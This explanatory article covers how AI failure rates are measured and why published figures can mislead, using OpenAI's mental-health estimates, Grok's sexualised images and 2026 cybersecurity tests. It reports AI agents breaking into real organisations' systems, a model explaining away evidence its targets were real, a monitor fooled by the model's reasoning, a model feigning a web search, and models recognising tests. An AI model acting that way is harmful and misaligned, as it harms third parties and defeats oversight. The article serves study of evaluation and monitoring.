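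A failure rate pooled across models can hide large differences between them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, or 8%. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The tenth was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. AISI also counted 19 separate actions, but most came from one agent's sustained effort, so runs are the better unit.

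### Why rates from tests differ from rates in use

Developers often test models on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. This is a good way to find faults and compare versions, but the failure rate on these prompts will usually be far higher than in ordinary use.

Short tests can understate how often long conversations go wrong. If one in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers is bad, a conversation with 10 answers has a 1% chance of containing a bad one, and a conversation with 200 answers has an 18% chance. The chance for long conversations will be higher still if the chatbot gets worse as a conversation goes on.

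Models can also often tell a test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it spots a test, the test will understate its failure rate, though spotting a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves.

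Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more realistic method. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. After release, they measured how often the same problems occurred in real use. Among problems whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those problems, predictions based on the difficult prompts were little better than chance, at 54% correct, compared with 92% for the new method.

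The method was much less reliable for exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. In one type of failure, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that 21-fold error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

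Failure rates also change after a model is released. For the typical problem, the rate varied more during a single model's time in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI may have adjusted the instructions that ChatGPT runs under. A rate measured in March may therefore not describe the model of the same name in May. Very rare failures are hard to measure for a different reason, which is that they may not appear even in a large sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

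Outsiders can use a rougher version of the method without OpenAI's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An estimate that rough can't confirm a claimed improvement of 20%, but it could cast serious doubt on a published rate that was ten times too low.

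### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap. OpenAI also reports that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a percentage seven times smaller than the per-user figure for the same problem.

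ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society calculated that these shares represented 1.2 million and 560,000 people. By February 2026, ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Extrapolating from the same shares would give 1.35 million and 630,000 people. OpenAI had warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved.

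News reports have included these figures alongside evidence of harm. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided him to it. The television station KTNV mentioned the lawsuit and a study calling for AI companies to fix how their chatbots respond to questions about suicide. Neither conflicts with the 0.15% figure, which is an estimate of the share of users who may be in danger and doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT answered badly or whether it made anyone's condition worse.

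OpenAI estimated that the rate of responses falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65% in real use, but it did not report the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each had one conversation about suicide or self-harm a week, 42,000 of them would still get a poor answer in the first case and 4,200 in the second, and the lawsuit would be compatible with either number.

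OpenAI did publish an absolute figure for one test, in which the new model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company had picked conversations likely to go wrong and said the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic", so applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would be a mistake.

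Even a complete set of transcripts wouldn't remove all disagreement. When clinicians judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. An outsider checking OpenAI's improvement would need the failure rates before and after the update, the grading rules, and a sample of the answers that clinicians found hard to judge.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent". It left out OpenAI's word "potential", which matters because an automated system flagged these users, and some flags will have been wrong.

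### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Nobody can read the conversations of 800 million people, so developers use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories and is often an AI model itself. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags. Its specificity is the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate combines the real cases it finds with its false alarms:

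$$\text{measured} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{measured} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. When the condition is rare, a tiny change in specificity makes an enormous difference. The next table starts from OpenAI's measured 0.15%, but the error rates are invented, with sensitivity at 80% throughout:

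| Invented specificity | True rate | People, out of 800 million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 500,000 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 1 million | 67% |
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5 million | 100% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 0.15% of unaffected users would produce a measured rate of 0.15% even if no users were affected. ChatGPT very likely has some affected users, but the measured rate means little without the classifier's error rates, which OpenAI did not publish with the estimates. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, comparing it to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

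Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views show content that breaks a rule, and 0.1% of the rest are wrongly flagged, about half of all flags are false. They found that the wrongly flagged content was rarely harmless and usually fell just short of breaking the rule. Similarly, a ChatGPT user wrongly flagged as suicidal may still be very unhappy.

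Dobi and colleagues also found that the rates they measured correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Pinterest keeps its actual rates secret, so outsiders can study only its method. OpenAI published results, but not the error rates needed to judge them.

A classifier can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) finds that an AI grader for agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. In one data set it reported no failures, a result that no formula can correct. If OpenAI's classifier had a sensitivity of 20% and never raised a false alarm, its reported rate of 0.15% would imply a true rate of 0.75%, or six million people.

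Measuring false alarms takes fairly little work. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 flagged users and found 334 real cases, they would know that about a third of the flags were correct. Finding missed cases is much harder. In the table's second row, the classifier misses about one user in 8,000, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of some 800,000 unflagged people to find 100 missed cases.

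Pinterest reduces this work by sampling more heavily from content that another program rates as risky, then giving those items less weight in the total to compensate. Dobi and colleagues advise measuring a classifier's errors on a sample drawn in the same way as the main one, because a collection of clear-cut examples would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

### Counting Grok's images from outside

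Outsiders don't need a developer's logs if the model posts its output in public. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photos. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis.

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Their totals come from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate. AI Forensics had examined another sample by 5 January for its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

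| Who | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | – |

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its random sample and scaled this up to the full set of 4.6 million images, giving an estimate of about three million. With a sample that large, chance would move the estimate by only about 30,000 either way. CCDH's total differs from that of Conger and colleagues mainly because the two groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Conger and colleagues describe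 their estimate as conservative. CCDH also covered 11 days, two more than Conger and colleagues.

CCDH's estimate for children is less certain. It identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which it scaled up to 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, but classification errors could matter more. A program that wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images would produce about 50 of those 101, so a person needs to check every image it flags. The same error rate would barely change the overall estimate of 65%.

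X and xAI did not respond when the Times asked for comment. X had limited Grok's image tool to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X barred everyone from using Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, which is a statement of policy that nobody can test against a rate.

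After the change, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A researcher who counted only bikinis would have concluded that X had almost solved the problem. The new limits also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual images in private. Outsiders can't sample those private images, so only xAI could say whether the total had fallen or users had moved elsewhere.

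Sampling public posts also depends on the platform allowing it. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent. X had sued CCDH in 2023 over how CCDH collected data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

Outsiders could not have sampled the cybersecurity tests in which AI models broke into real companies in 2026, because the transcripts were private. Anthropic began searching its own test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.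 The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed, so a database of victims' reports would have contained neither case.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

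Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though Anthropic had found one more failure. The larger total includes many transcripts in which the model had no hacking task. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was told to hack something and actually had internet access.

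The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. In the most serious incident, another of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

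Anthropic also simulated the situation, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The company cautions that it designed the simulation to provoke such behaviour and that it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in practice. The 82% therefore can't replace the rate from the search. It is evidence of what the model may do in that unusual position, and the search shows how rarely the company's tests put the model there with a live connection.

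Anthropic changed its explanation as well as its count. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a configuration error had given the models internet access they had been told they didn't have. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It admitted that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements about them. METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

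Meta and Google disclosed much less. One of Meta's models hacked another company during a test. According to Fortune (2026), The Information reported the incident before Meta confirmed it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

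Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular, which ran the test, told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, and said it had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Sabin doesn't say how many runs were searched, so readers can't tell whether the three intrusions came from a few hundred runs or a hundred thousand.

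Irregular was also involved in the tests at Anthropic and Meta, and it said the Gemini incidents involved the same underlying security problems as the others. Adding up the cases at all three developers would therefore partly count one fault in the testing arrangements several times. How the models behaved once online is a separate question, and the differences between them matter there.

Journalists can find cases that a company has kept quiet about. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). But checking during a test finds failures faster than journalism or a later search. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

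### What a checkable claim would disclose

The developer of the invented chatbot could publish a claim like this:

> From 2 to 8 March, version 4.1 gave dangerous advice about self-harm in about 3,000 of 50 million conversations. We ran a classifier on a random sample of one million. Clinicians confirmed 48 of the conversations it flagged, and we estimate that the classifier finds 80% of such cases. Sampling error alone gives a range of 2,200 to 4,000 for the total. The sample excludes business customers and deleted chats.

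Readers can check the estimate by dividing 48 by 0.8, which gives 60 failures per million conversations, or 3,000 in 50 million. They can also dispute the classifier's 80% detection rate. If it finds only 40% of cases, the total doubles to 6,000.

To support the claim, the developer would need to publish its written definition of dangerous advice, with borderline examples on both sides, and explain how it arrived at the 80%. It should also give the number of conversations with people in crisis, because 3,000 failures would be a rate of 3% among 100,000 such conversations but 0.03% among 10 million. If the method changes, the developer should recalculate at least one old figure with the new method so that readers can compare the results.

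Exclusions matter here, as they did in Facebook's faulty data set. The study by Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. There were good privacy and technical reasons for these exclusions, but the study's rates may not apply to the people and uses it left out.

For an agent, the developer should publish how many tasks and hours the agent ran and what it had permission to do. The models in the 2026 cybersecurity tests ran without some or all of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. A developer that says it searched its records and found nothing more should also publish the number of runs it searched and the share of known or planted cases it found.

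Developers could go further and publish a predicted failure rate before each release, followed by the measured rate, as Williams and colleagues propose. If a company's predictions were usually within a factor of two, outsiders would have a reason to trust its next one. They would also be able to see a 21-fold miss.

The conversations would have to stay private, but an assessor with access to the logs could draw a second random sample of a million conversations and have different clinicians grade it. If they confirmed 90 cases instead of 48, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer would have to find out whether its sample, its classifier or its clinicians had missed the rest.
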